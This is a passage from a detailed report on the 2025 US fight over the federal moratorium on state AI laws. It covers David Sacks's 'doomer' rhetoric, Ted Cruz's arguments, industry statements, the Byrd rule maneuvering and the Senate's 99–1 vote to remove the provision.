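Sacks said there was "some nonzero risk of AI growing into a superintelligence that's beyond our control". He found it hard to put a number on the risk but said he thought about it "all the time". He objected to people who focused on that risk and ignored others, especially the risk that China would win the AI race. He put the chance of China winning at perhaps 30% and the existential risk at "probably a much lower percentage". He argued that if the United States burdened its own companies to remove every trace of existential risk, China would not follow those rules and would probably win.

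Mowshowitz disagreed with both estimates but accepted that a reasonable person could hold them. He answered that both outcomes are very bad but one is far worse than the other.

Suppose the existential risk is 3%. A 30% chance of China winning is ten times as high, but it is still the smaller worry if human extinction is more than ten times as bad as Chinese leadership in AI, and most people would say it is. To defend his ranking, Sacks would need to show either that the existential risk is tiny or that regulation would barely reduce it.

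Sacks said that neither Biden's order nor the diffusion rule would have prevented the "most existential risks", and that he was "all ears" if anyone worked out how to do so. That is a serious objection to those two policies as protection against superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the diffusion rule was mainly meant to hold back China, which would give America time to look for a solution. Sacks had already rejected that explanation, arguing that the officials behind the rule were driven by "doomerism" and only later presented themselves as hard-liners on China.

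Friedberg questioned whether AI was a race. Nobody asks who won the industrial revolution, he said, because it made people richer everywhere. Sacks agreed that AI had no finish line but compared the competition to an arms race, in which a lead of even six months might matter. He defined winning as the world running on American technology, with a market share of 80% or 90%. He said China holding 80% would mean "big trouble". That would be a serious loss for the United States, but very different from losing control of a superintelligence.

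Sacks also applied "doomer" to worries unrelated to superintelligence. When Calacanis suggested that AI was behind Microsoft's recent decision to cut 6,000 jobs, Sacks answered that people now tied every layoff to AI "to feed this doomer story". He said that giving the government more power before mass unemployment had appeared would be "a total power grab". Mowshowitz agreed with him about the timing, since governments can respond to unemployment after it happens, and added that he knew of no serious calls to act sooner.

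Mowshowitz complained that the hosts confused fears of job losses with fears of human extinction, which are mostly held by different people. He suspected that by "existential risk" they meant the effect on jobs. Sacks had defined the term correctly earlier in the show, so he knew the difference, but he moved from one worry to the other as if the same campaign had invented both.

### Did Open Philanthropy or Anthropic ask for a pause?

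Mowshowitz wrote that the hosts had accused effective altruists, Open Philanthropy and perhaps Anthropic of wanting a pause in AI development. He said this was "unequivocally false" of Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and the vast majority of effective altruist work.

No one on the show seems to have made the accusation. In a full machine transcript of the All-In Podcast episode, the word "pause" appears once, when Calacanis interrupts Sacks to say "let's just pause here for a minute". Video Highlight's *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, an automated summary of the same video, does not include the accusation either. Mowshowitz may have misread the interruption.

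Sacks was factually right about Anthropic as of mid-2025. The company was building some of the most powerful models in the world, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, had written at length about the need to stay ahead of China. "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it," Amodei said that spring, arguing that the most anyone could do was steer. Anthropic had also obtained major concessions on California's SB 1047 and then declined to endorse the bill, which frustrated people who wanted it to speak up more.

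Mowshowitz gave less support for his claim about Open Philanthropy. A grant-maker can fund groups that make demands it doesn't make itself, so its own position does not show what its grantees wanted. The best-known call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute, which Buterin had funded.

### The missing moratorium

Later in the episode the hosts spent nearly 25 minutes on the budget bill, discussing spending cuts, growth forecasts and electricity. Mowshowitz pointed out that they never mentioned the moratorium, and the transcript confirms this. Sacks used the word "doomers" only once in that discussion, when he said people should stop being doomers about AI's effect on productivity.

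To explain why the bill left out some spending cuts, Sacks described the Byrd rule, which limits what the Senate can put in a budget bill that needs only a simple majority. Mowshowitz thought the moratorium almost certainly broke the same rule.

Sacks said he was talking about "doomers" because of chip exports. The administration had just agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, and some former Biden officials opposed the deal because they feared it would help China. Sacks called this concern a "rebranding" by people who really wanted to lock down computing power, and said many Republicans did not realize "where the ideology is really coming from". He wanted to expose these people and said they needed to be "Loomered", a reference to Laura Loomer, an activist known for campaigning to get officials fired for disloyalty to Trump.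 Mowshowitz answered that many people sincerely worried about China think the best way to beat it is to keep advanced chips out of the wrong hands.

The moratorium was nevertheless part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The evening before the episode came out, Albergotti reported that Anthropic had been lobbying members of Congress to vote against preemption of state AI laws, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Anthropic declined to comment. At a recent White House meeting, he wrote, officials had complained about the lobbying and about the hiring of Kelly and Chhabra. Amodei's forecast about jobs had also annoyed them.

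On the show, Sacks raised the same two hires and the same forecast but didn't mention the lobbying. The All-In Podcast show notes link to Albergotti's report, though the hosts may have recorded before it appeared. Mowshowitz took the whole segment as a warning to Anthropic to back off, a plausible inference given what officials had been saying in private. Albergotti thought the lobbying would probably make little difference, because the moratorium already faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts.

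### Sacks's posts and speeches in June

Sacks made the same case on X. Around the time of the episode, Barack Obama shared a New York Times article by Kevin Roose about AI and jobs that quoted Amodei. Obama called for public discussion of how to get the benefits of AI and limit the harm. Sacks wrote that Obama's post was "not an accident" and belonged to "an influence operation" whose goal was "Global AI Governance". He wrote that the organizers were effective altruist billionaires with a history of funding left-wing causes. He said it was fine to worry about AI but warned that people who repeated these claims uncritically might be falling for the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex", a phrase he took from the title of Weiss-Blatt's article.

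Sacks offered no evidence that Obama had coordinated with anyone. Mowshowitz said Obama's appeal had almost no content and saw no connection between a news story about jobs and a campaign about extinction. Amodei links the two subjects by warning about both, but that is far from evidence of an operation that includes a former president.

In another post that June, Sacks wrote that "doomers" had been caught off guard by DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had surprised much of the industry the previous winter. He said they had claimed that America was years ahead, that China's leaders cared little about AI and preferred stability, and that China would slow down if America did. He called these claims "profoundly wrong" and added that many of the same people had earlier "tried to ban American models now currently in use".

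Mowshowitz replied that America was still ahead, though by less, and that many of the people Sacks mocked had been following DeepSeek before it became famous. He said nobody had tested whether China would slow down if America did, because America had never slowed. He added that most of those worried about AI had suggested asking China to slow down, not promised that it would.

Of Sacks's claims in these weeks, the one about banning models came closest to describing an actual proposal. It is partly true, since the Center for AI Safety's early proposed limit would have ruled out most versions of Llama 2. Mowshowitz said that very few people had wanted such bans and that he had criticized them for it at the time. Sacks attributed their position to "many of the Doomers" and did not mention that the center had since changed its position.

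Sacks defended the moratorium in June with a different argument, calling it the "correct small government position", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. That description suits people who mainly want less regulation of companies better than conservatives who think small government means leaving decisions to the states. Some conservative Republicans in the House had vowed to oppose the provision.

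On June 10, when the moratorium was before the Senate, Sacks called for the government to cut red tape that held back AI, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s AI and Crypto Czar touts AI policy that prioritizes U.S. proliferation* (2025). He was speaking at an Amazon Web Services event for public agencies. CIO Dive reported that he named three elements of winning the AI race: out-innovating the competition, building the most AI infrastructure and developing the biggest AI ecosystem. He had given much the same list on the podcast, where he said "doomerism" had driven the Biden administration to do the opposite.

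## How much did Ted Cruz and industry groups use the same argument?

Ted Cruz made a large part of Sacks's argument in the summer of 2024, though he didn't use the word "doomer" or name anyone. By 2025 he had largely dropped it. While he was trying to pass the moratorium, he blamed AI regulation on Europe, Joe Biden and the American left. The trade groups that supported him wrote mostly about the cost of complying with many different state laws. Investors at Andreessen Horowitz complained about "doomerism", mainly on the firm's own podcast.

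### Cruz's attack on Big Tech and Big Government

In July 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, Cruz was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, which was about to vote on a group of AI bills. In an opening statement, which his staff published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he attributed such bills to wealthy AI entrepreneurs who exaggerate how dangerous their products are and ask the government to save them from themselves. He said their companies place former employees in federal agencies and Congress, where they write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy, which protects the companies from smaller competitors. Cruz called this regulatory capture, meaning that firms shape regulation to suit themselves and burden their rivals.

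He said the existential dangers were "all theoretical" and that the exaggeration would make science fiction writers laugh. But he accepted that some risks deserved laws now, such as cybersecurity flaws and fake sexual images of real people.

Sacks told a similar story ten months later, but his network began with a donor, Open Philanthropy, and his examples were officials who had left the government for Anthropic. In Cruz's version, the companies were in charge and people moved from industry into government. Cruz named no company or employee, so nobody could check this. The Horizon fellowships, which had reached his own committee, would have partly fit his claim, but a grant-maker funded them, not an AI company.

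The bills Cruz was attacking were also far milder than the proposals Weiss-Blatt collected. One came from a fellow Republican, John Thune, now the Senate majority leader. According to Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*, a Houston Chronicle profile from the summer of 2025, Thune's bill would have told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to monitor dangerous AI activity and had the Commerce Department enforce the rules. Another, from the committee's Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, would have created places to test AI and let the government's AI Safety Institute develop standards.

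### The letter about foreign influence

Four months later, on November 21, 2024, soon after Trump's election, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) posted in full, he argued that the Centre should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work in the United States for foreign interests to disclose it.

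As evidence, Cruz cited the Centre's comments on proposed federal AI policies, its staff's lobbying of officials in Washington, and a conference it was about to host in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. He added that most of its directors were foreign citizens and that its American branch was a shell with a "virtual office". The law exempts scholarly work, but Cruz argued in a footnote that the exemption covers only groups that do nothing else. He did not show that a foreign government had directed or paid for the Centre's lobbying. The Centre told Reuters it was aware of his request.

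Cruz's letter, like Sacks's accusation, was about who is behind AI policy, but Cruz described a different enemy. He wrote that people who warned of AI's "risks" meant disinformation, bias and environmental damage, and that they wanted to control what Americans could say. He accused the Centre of focusing on "left-wing social policy" because it mentioned unemployment and inequality. He also named Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn that humans could lose control of AI, but quoted him only on fake news. The letter does not mention extinction, effective altruism, Open Philanthropy, licensing or a pause.

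The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the letter, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), likewise blamed European governments and the Biden administration. Near the end of the letter, Cruz warned that the "radical left" would import European censorship along with European AI rules.

### Cruz during the moratorium fight

On May 8, 2025, Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, opened its hearing on AI with a choice between American freedom and "the command and control policies of Europe". In the transcript, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he says that the American and European economies were nearly the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He attributed almost all of the difference to technology and shale oil and gas. Shale has nothing to do with internet rules, so the comparison does not show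 how much light regulation contributed.

Cruz also told the hearing that Biden's executive order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and so inspired state legislatures to copy it. He mentioned the AI industry only to say that many in it had "foolishly" supported such rules. He was portraying the companies as gullible, whereas a year earlier he had said they were behind a scheme.

That change suited the hearing, because Cruz could hardly argue that large AI companies were secretly behind state regulation while one of them was asking him to override it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulations", according to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*.

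Cruz nonetheless opposed even mild measures. At the hearing he called standards a "code word for regulation", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

In June Cruz relied on the patchwork argument and on party loyalty. MLex's *US Senator Cruz issues latest text of budget bill* (2025) quotes a summary of the provision in which he argued that no one state should be able to write AI policy for all the others. Three days later, on June 28, he told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, that Republicans who voted to remove the moratorium would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". He said Colorado's law "turns AI into the left's DEI police" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He also claimed that without the moratorium, a person who asked an AI for directions to a supermarket would get advice on gender surgery for their child.

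Nothing in Colorado's act resembles that. The act did concern discrimination, so his complaint about DEI had some connection to it, however exaggerated.

Of all the state measures, California's SB 1047 had the best claim to be a product of the AI safety movement, because the director of the Center for AI Safety had worked on it with its sponsor. That made it the easiest one to blame on doomers, but Cruz said that Newsom had vetoed it because it was "so left wing". His explanation does not fit the facts well, since many Democrats in Congress had asked Newsom to veto the bill, including eight from California who signed a joint letter.

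On his podcast, Cruz asked Elon Musk how likely it was that machines would take over the world, and Musk put the chance at 10–20% within ten years. Cruz answered that if killer robots were coming, he wanted them to be American and not Chinese. Sacks had made a similar argument about the risk of losing to China, but Cruz did not accuse anyone of inventing the danger.

Cruz had also expressed alarm about AI himself. In late June, the Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, was preparing advertisements to remind conservative viewers of this, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). They would show Cruz and other conservatives worrying about superhuman AI "going rogue". Given that record, mocking others as doomers would have been risky for him.

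After the Senate removed the moratorium, Cruz tried again with a new legislative framework. In a September 10 statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, he listed five aims, including preventing a patchwork of state rules. He also introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies ask for two-year waivers from federal regulations. He called the race with China "existential to the future of the American economy".

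At the same hearing, Cruz asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, why California's and Colorado's laws were a threat. According to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, Kratsios called the varying state laws "anti-innovation" and said they favored large companies that could afford to comply. Cruz repeated his comparison with Europe at two media summits that month. The excerpts in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* include no attack on safety groups.

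### What the moratorium's supporters wrote

In late June 2025 Cruz's staff gathered endorsements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. It contains eleven statements, ten from trade associations and conservative groups and one from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Their main arguments break down as follows, with some statements making several:

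| Argument | Statements | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| America's global lead or competitiveness | 6 | American Innovators Network, Americans for Prosperity, Consumer Technology Association, Information Technology Industry Council, National Association of Manufacturers, Technology Councils of North America |
| A "patchwork" of state laws | 5 | American Innovators Network, Americans for Prosperity, National Association of Manufacturers, Technology Councils of North America, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
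| The burden on startups or small businesses | 4 | American Innovators Network, Americans for Prosperity, Technology Councils of North America, U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| The need for national rules or standards | 4 | Consumer Technology Association, Information Technology Industry Council, National Retail Federation, Technology Councils of North America |
| China, by name | 1 | American Innovators Network |
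| Doomers, safety groups or their funders | 0 | None |

No one mentioned existential risk or "woke AI" either. The Club for Growth came closest to attacking the laws' authors when it warned that California and Colorado should not "regulate AI to death". Americans for Tax Reform mostly praised the bill's provision for auctioning radio frequencies.

Cruz emphasized China much more than these supporters did. In the introduction to the collection, his staff promised that the provision would help America beat China. Only one of the eleven supporters named the country, though several wrote about a global race. Outside the collection, the head of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, told The Texas Tribune that "we're in a race with China".

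Cruz's staff selected the statements and shortened several of them, so the count shows how the campaign wanted to present itself to senators. It is good evidence of the campaign's public argument, but little evidence of what lobbyists told senators in private.

Some supporters also made concessions that Sacks did not. Rinehart wrote that "we need smart AI regulation" and saw the moratorium as a way to get it right. The National Retail Federation said there was much to learn from states that already regulated AI, though it wanted to stop them from enforcing their laws.

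### Adam Thierer and the "learning period"

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute did more than anyone else in these hearings to explain the reasoning behind the moratorium. On May 21, 2025, the day before the House passed it, he told a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that "fear-based regulatory policies" from Europe and the states were squeezing American developers. He called these pressures the "Brussels effect" and the "Sacramento effect", meaning that companies everywhere end up following the rules of one large, strict market.

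"Fear-based" is a criticism of motives, like "doomer" but milder. But Thierer was criticizing a habit of regulating before harm appears, which he associated with European governments, and he did not claim that anyone had paid for the fear. His written testimony, *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, even cited an Open Philanthropy research paper to support the claim that AI could greatly speed up economic growth. Ten days later, Sacks described the same organization as funding the doomers.

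He proposed a "learning period" in which Congress would suspend state and local rules on AI while the technology was young, so that lawmakers could see which problems arose. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply, and states could pass new laws that did not single out AI.

Thierer's main model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. It barred states and cities from taxing internet access, though states that already did so could continue. It also barred "multiple" taxes on online sales, where two states tax the same sale without crediting each other's tax, and "discriminatory" taxes, which treat an online purchase worse than the same purchase in a shop. States could still collect ordinary sales taxes. Cruz told the May hearing that the act imposed a ten-year moratorium, but the original moratorium lasted three years. Congress kept renewing it and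 made it permanent in 2016.

The AI moratorium would have been far broader than the moratorium on taxing internet access, and it would have stopped states from enforcing laws they had already passed. Lawmakers might also have learned less from it. A state can measure the revenue it loses by not taxing internet access, but if it cannot enforce its AI law, neither it nor other states can find out whether the law works.

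Thierer answered in later testimony that states are useful laboratories only if their experiments stay within their borders. When California passes a strict law, companies tend to follow it nationwide, and other states lose the chance to try lighter rules.

He also cited the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which limited safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft. That law restrained a federal agency, not the states, and it allowed the agency to act after a serious accident. It supports waiting before regulating, but not stopping states from regulating.

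Digital Liberty, a project of Americans for Tax Reform, wrote approvingly in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* that Congress had renewed the 1998 moratorium until "everyone was used to it" and then made it permanent. That history gave senators who thought they were voting for a pause reason to ask whether a learning period would ever end.

Other speakers at the House hearing blamed Europe too. In the transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that bills in Colorado, California, Texas and Virginia "echo Europe's approach". Supporters of the moratorium thus gave different explanations for state AI laws. Cruz traced them to Biden's order and Heather to the European Union, while Sacks would soon blame effective altruists and their donors. These influences could overlap, but each speaker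 blamed the one that suited his argument, and none showed how it had influenced lawmakers in any particular state.

On September 18, after the moratorium had failed, Thierer told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress could either try another moratorium or override specific kinds of state law (Thierer 2025, *Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He listed state regulation of frontier models first, reasoning that one state's rules would affect the whole country and that state officials lacked the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge the risks. He wanted NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety of these models, and thought Congress could give them more money and authority. This is a serious argument for federal control that also takes the risks of frontier models seriously. He disagreed with supporters of the California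 and New York laws mainly about which level of government should regulate these models, and how heavily.

### Andreessen Horowitz on its own podcast

Andreessen Horowitz used the language of fear and doom more freely, but not everywhere. In December 2024 Martin Casado (2024), a general partner at the firm, wrote a Fortune commentary headlined "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". In August 2025 he and another partner, Anjney Midha, discussed AI policy on the firm's podcast with its host, Erik Torenberg. The published summary of the episode, *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), said it would explain how the debate over AI "got captured by doomerism", and criticized people who had compared open models to nuclear weapons.

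The episode also covered "marginal risk", the danger a technology adds to what people could already do without it. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only what a library would, its marginal risk is low, whatever the motives of the people who warned about it. A firm that held this view could have argued against safety laws without mentioning doomers.

In September, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), a policy paper addressed to state lawmakers, set out a16z's commerce clause argument. Four days later the firm released *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (Perault and McCune, 2025), a podcast episode with Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, and Collin McCune, its head of government affairs. They repeated the firm's position that laws should regulate harmful uses of AI and not the development of models. But the chapter list in a16z's transcript also has entries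 on "fear narratives" and on licensing regimes and open-source bans. Listeners heard about the drastic proposals of 2023 and 2024, while the paper's summary for legislators was about the proper roles of Congress and the states.

The firm's allies in Washington were just as restrained. Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator launched the American Innovators Network in April 2025, according to Axios' *Little Tech launches new policy coalition* (2025). Cruz's collection includes the network's statement on behalf of startups. In *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, the network promised to have supporters in all 50 states contact their senators and to help state lawmakers write model AI bills.

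In June the network sent New York's legislators a memo against the RAISE Act, which covers catastrophic risks from frontier models. The passage that City & State (2025) quoted begins, "We support thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications", and warns that the bills would damage New York as a center for new companies. It doesn't criticize doomers, though the act's subject gave the network an obvious opportunity to do so.

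### Why the trade groups may have avoided the word

People mostly said "doomer" to audiences that already agreed with them, on X and on investor-hosted podcasts, and rarely to legislators whose votes they needed. Even Sacks talked about infrastructure and red tape at the Amazon event for public agencies in June. Cruz's 2024 speech was a partial exception, because he accused the industry of a scheme in a formal committee session. But he was in the minority then and wanted to stop other people's bills, whereas in 2025 he had to win votes for his own.

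None of the supporting statements explains why it leaves out doomers, so the reason has to be inferred. The most likely one is that the charge against doomers had little to do with the complaints of the groups' members. Retailers and manufacturers use AI to hire people or manage stock, and a law like Colorado's could affect them directly. They had little reason to care who funded research on superintelligence.

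The technology associations also had reason to be cautious because heads of leading AI companies had warned that AI might cause human extinction, and ridiculing the idea would have meant ridiculing them. In addition, several groups were asking for federal rules, which is hard to do while calling regulation an extremist project.

The label also did not fit most of the people they had to persuade or answer. Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, two of the Republican senators most opposed to the moratorium, could not plausibly be described as members of a left-wing network. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research center that studies the power of technology companies, was the main critic among the witnesses at the House hearing. She talked about scams that cloned a relative's voice, software that had wrongly accused 40,000 people in Michigan of fraud, and a 14-year-old who had killed himself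 after becoming attached to a chatbot.

One opponent, Mark Beall, fit Sacks's description much better. He had co-written Gladstone AI's plan to license frontier developers and had become president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In The Texas Tribune's article on the lobbying, the moratorium's supporters talked about China and the patchwork of state laws without mentioning his plan. Beall didn't mention extinction either. He compared the moratorium to free trade agreements, which he said had also put innovation first and "had consequences for the American people". That argument was more likely to move Trump's voters than a warning about superintelligence.

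## Why did the Senate remove the moratorium by 99 votes to 1?

The moratorium collapsed on the night of June 30, 2025, when Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise she had made with Ted Cruz a day earlier. Cruz probably no longer had the votes, and Republican leaders apparently preferred a lopsided defeat to a close one. Fewer senators therefore opposed the idea than voted to remove it. Opponents mostly talked about children, musicians, states' rights and large technology firms, and hardly any of them mentioned AI escaping human control.

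### What the House passed

The House text, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces in full, would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last term covered any process that used machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce a score or recommendation that materially influenced a human decision. States and cities could not have enforced special rules for software that ranks job applicants or suggests rents, or for chatbots and frontier models.

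The House exempted laws that made AI easier to use, as long as they put no requirements on AI that didn't also apply to comparable technologies. It also exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty, so a state could still have prosecuted someone under a law that made certain deepfakes a crime. But Washington State's law on election deepfakes, which lets candidates sue, has no criminal penalty, so it could not have been enforced for a decade.

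The ban was in a section that otherwise gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems, and at least one Republican voted for the bill without noticing it. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote in June that she would have voted no if she had known about it, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*.

### Turning a ban into a budget item

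Cruz had to get the ban past the Senate's Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision in a budget bill that does not change federal spending or revenue, or that changes them only as a side effect of some other purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid, and overriding a valid objection takes 60 votes. A ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money, so the House text would probably have failed.

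Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of federal money. His text, which Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* (2025) dates to June 5, added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which helps states bring fast internet service to places that lack it. States that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The program was already worth $42.45 billion, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

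Whether by mistake or by design, the first draft still contained the plain nationwide ban alongside the new condition. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, noticed this. Alvarez adds that Cruz had dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. That put at risk laws such as Utah's, which extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who followed the text closely, told Transformer that the new money was "a fig leaf".

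The parliamentarian cleared Cruz's revised text on the weekend of June 21. According to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025), it helped that Cruz had set aside $25 million for AI infrastructure contracts and that parts of the section now had small official cost estimates. Democrats then argued that states could lose all their broadband money, and the parliamentarian reopened her review. She allowed the provision on June 27, on condition that it affected only the new $500 million (Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025)).

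That condition left Cruz with a dilemma. Split evenly among the 50 states, $500 million comes to $10 million each, and California or New York would hardly have given up its AI laws for that. The whole program comes to almost $850 million a state, which few governors could have refused, but using all of it as leverage broke the Byrd rule. Cruz warned that dropping the provision would surrender the AI race to China, which was hard to believe if, as he assured colleagues, only the new money was at stake.

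The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, thought courts would probably read the text as covering the whole program. Arnold and Bullock (2025) described a second problem in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*. Nothing in the text limited the penalty to losing the grant, so an AI company could probably have sued to stop a state from enforcing a law, or used the moratorium as a defense. Courts had interpreted similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act that way. The grant condition would then have worked as an ordinary ban in any state that accepted the money. Arnold and Bullock wrote that both problems were still in the text on the afternoon of June 30.

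### The compromise with Blackburn

Blackburn worried mainly about the moratorium's effect on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. Nashville's music industry had campaigned for the law. On June 28 Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that his text "explicitly and unambiguously excluded" the act because the moratorium left laws of general application alone. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skremetti, thought the law was still at risk. Blackburn had proposed a two-year pause instead, but Cruz rejected it.

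On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium. Their amendment exempted some state laws, including those on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn also hoped Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Politico reporting cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

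However, the listed laws would survive only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". At 9:55 that evening LawAI published an analysis of the new wording, *The AI Moratorium*, in which Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out that the ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI systems, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. They also argued, based on the placement of a comma, that the condition applied to every law on the list, not just the last item. They concluded that the amendment would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about, and that companies would fight over it in court even if another reading was possible.

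The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, considered the five-year version worse than the original in one respect. Its new test would also let companies challenge common law, the judge-made rules on matters such as negligence and fraud. The federation's statement is one of many in *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, which the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats compiled on June 30.

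Some warnings were overstated. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the amendment would block old laws against robocalls, including one Arkansas passed in 1981 (Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). A machine that dials numbers from a list would not obviously count as AI, even under the House's broad definitions.

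Advocacy groups took LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while Steve Bannon, the right-wing podcaster and former Trump adviser, and Mike Davis, a conservative activist, reportedly called Blackburn's office. Late that evening Blackburn backed out, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole moratorium.

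### The vote

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47. An amendment fails on a tie, so Blackburn and Cantwell's amendment needed at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. On June 27, The Texas Tribune named Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as Cruz's firmest Republican opponents. Susan Collins of Maine also put her name to the final amendment, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. If all five and every Democrat had voted against Cruz, he would have lost 52 to 48.

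Cruz still hoped to win that evening, but he gave up overnight and supported the amendment himself. Senators voted shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. They had already taken at least 45 votes on the budget bill in that session, and this was the first amendment to pass, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

Neil Chilson, who supported the moratorium, said the vote "was not a 'preference cascade'" in which senators revealed what they really thought. He said Republican leaders wanted a 100–0 vote to reunite their members before the vote on the whole bill, and to signal that the tally did not show how senators were actually divided. He called it "a really close win" for the other side. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had opposed the moratorium, quoted Chilson's account in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* and accepted it, though he thought support had started to collapse before the leaders stepped in.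 Chilson had reason to play down the defeat, but the number of Republican opponents fits his account.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Mowshowitz thought Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle, but Tillis told The Dispatch that China was not regulating AI province by province and that a patchwork of state laws would slow America down. He had just announced his retirement, so he did not face a primary election.

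Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups". They noted that he left out the many Republican officials who had opposed him. The list they gave doesn't include doomers or effective altruists either.

### Who opposed the moratorium, and why

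State officials were defending their own powers and laws. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led the letter from seventeen Republican governors, who endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up states' power to protect their citizens. Forty attorneys general from both parties and 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, also objected. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Texas had just passed protections for children and that its legislature would not meet again for two years.

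Hawley worried about jobs, and asked The Dispatch whether America would still have assistants, accountants, lawyers and truck drivers if AI's enthusiasts were right. Bannon and Davis attacked the technology companies. On Bannon's show, Davis called the provision an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", the Associated Press reported in *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Many conservatives were still angry at social media firms for removing posts during the Covid pandemic and around elections. The Heritage Foundation, a prominent conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium.

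Child-safety groups had begun opposing the moratorium earlier than most. On May 21, the day before the House vote, Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children and technology, helped lead a letter from 77 organizations. In June Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Songwriters of North America objected that its members would lose legal protection against the use of AI to exploit their work or likeness. The longshore workers' union wanted states to be able to protect jobs from automation.

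Religious opponents wanted different things. The United Church of Christ's media ministry asked senators to strike the provision, and evangelical groups also opposed it. The Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May said they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly", not slowing down. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, went much further and told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors".

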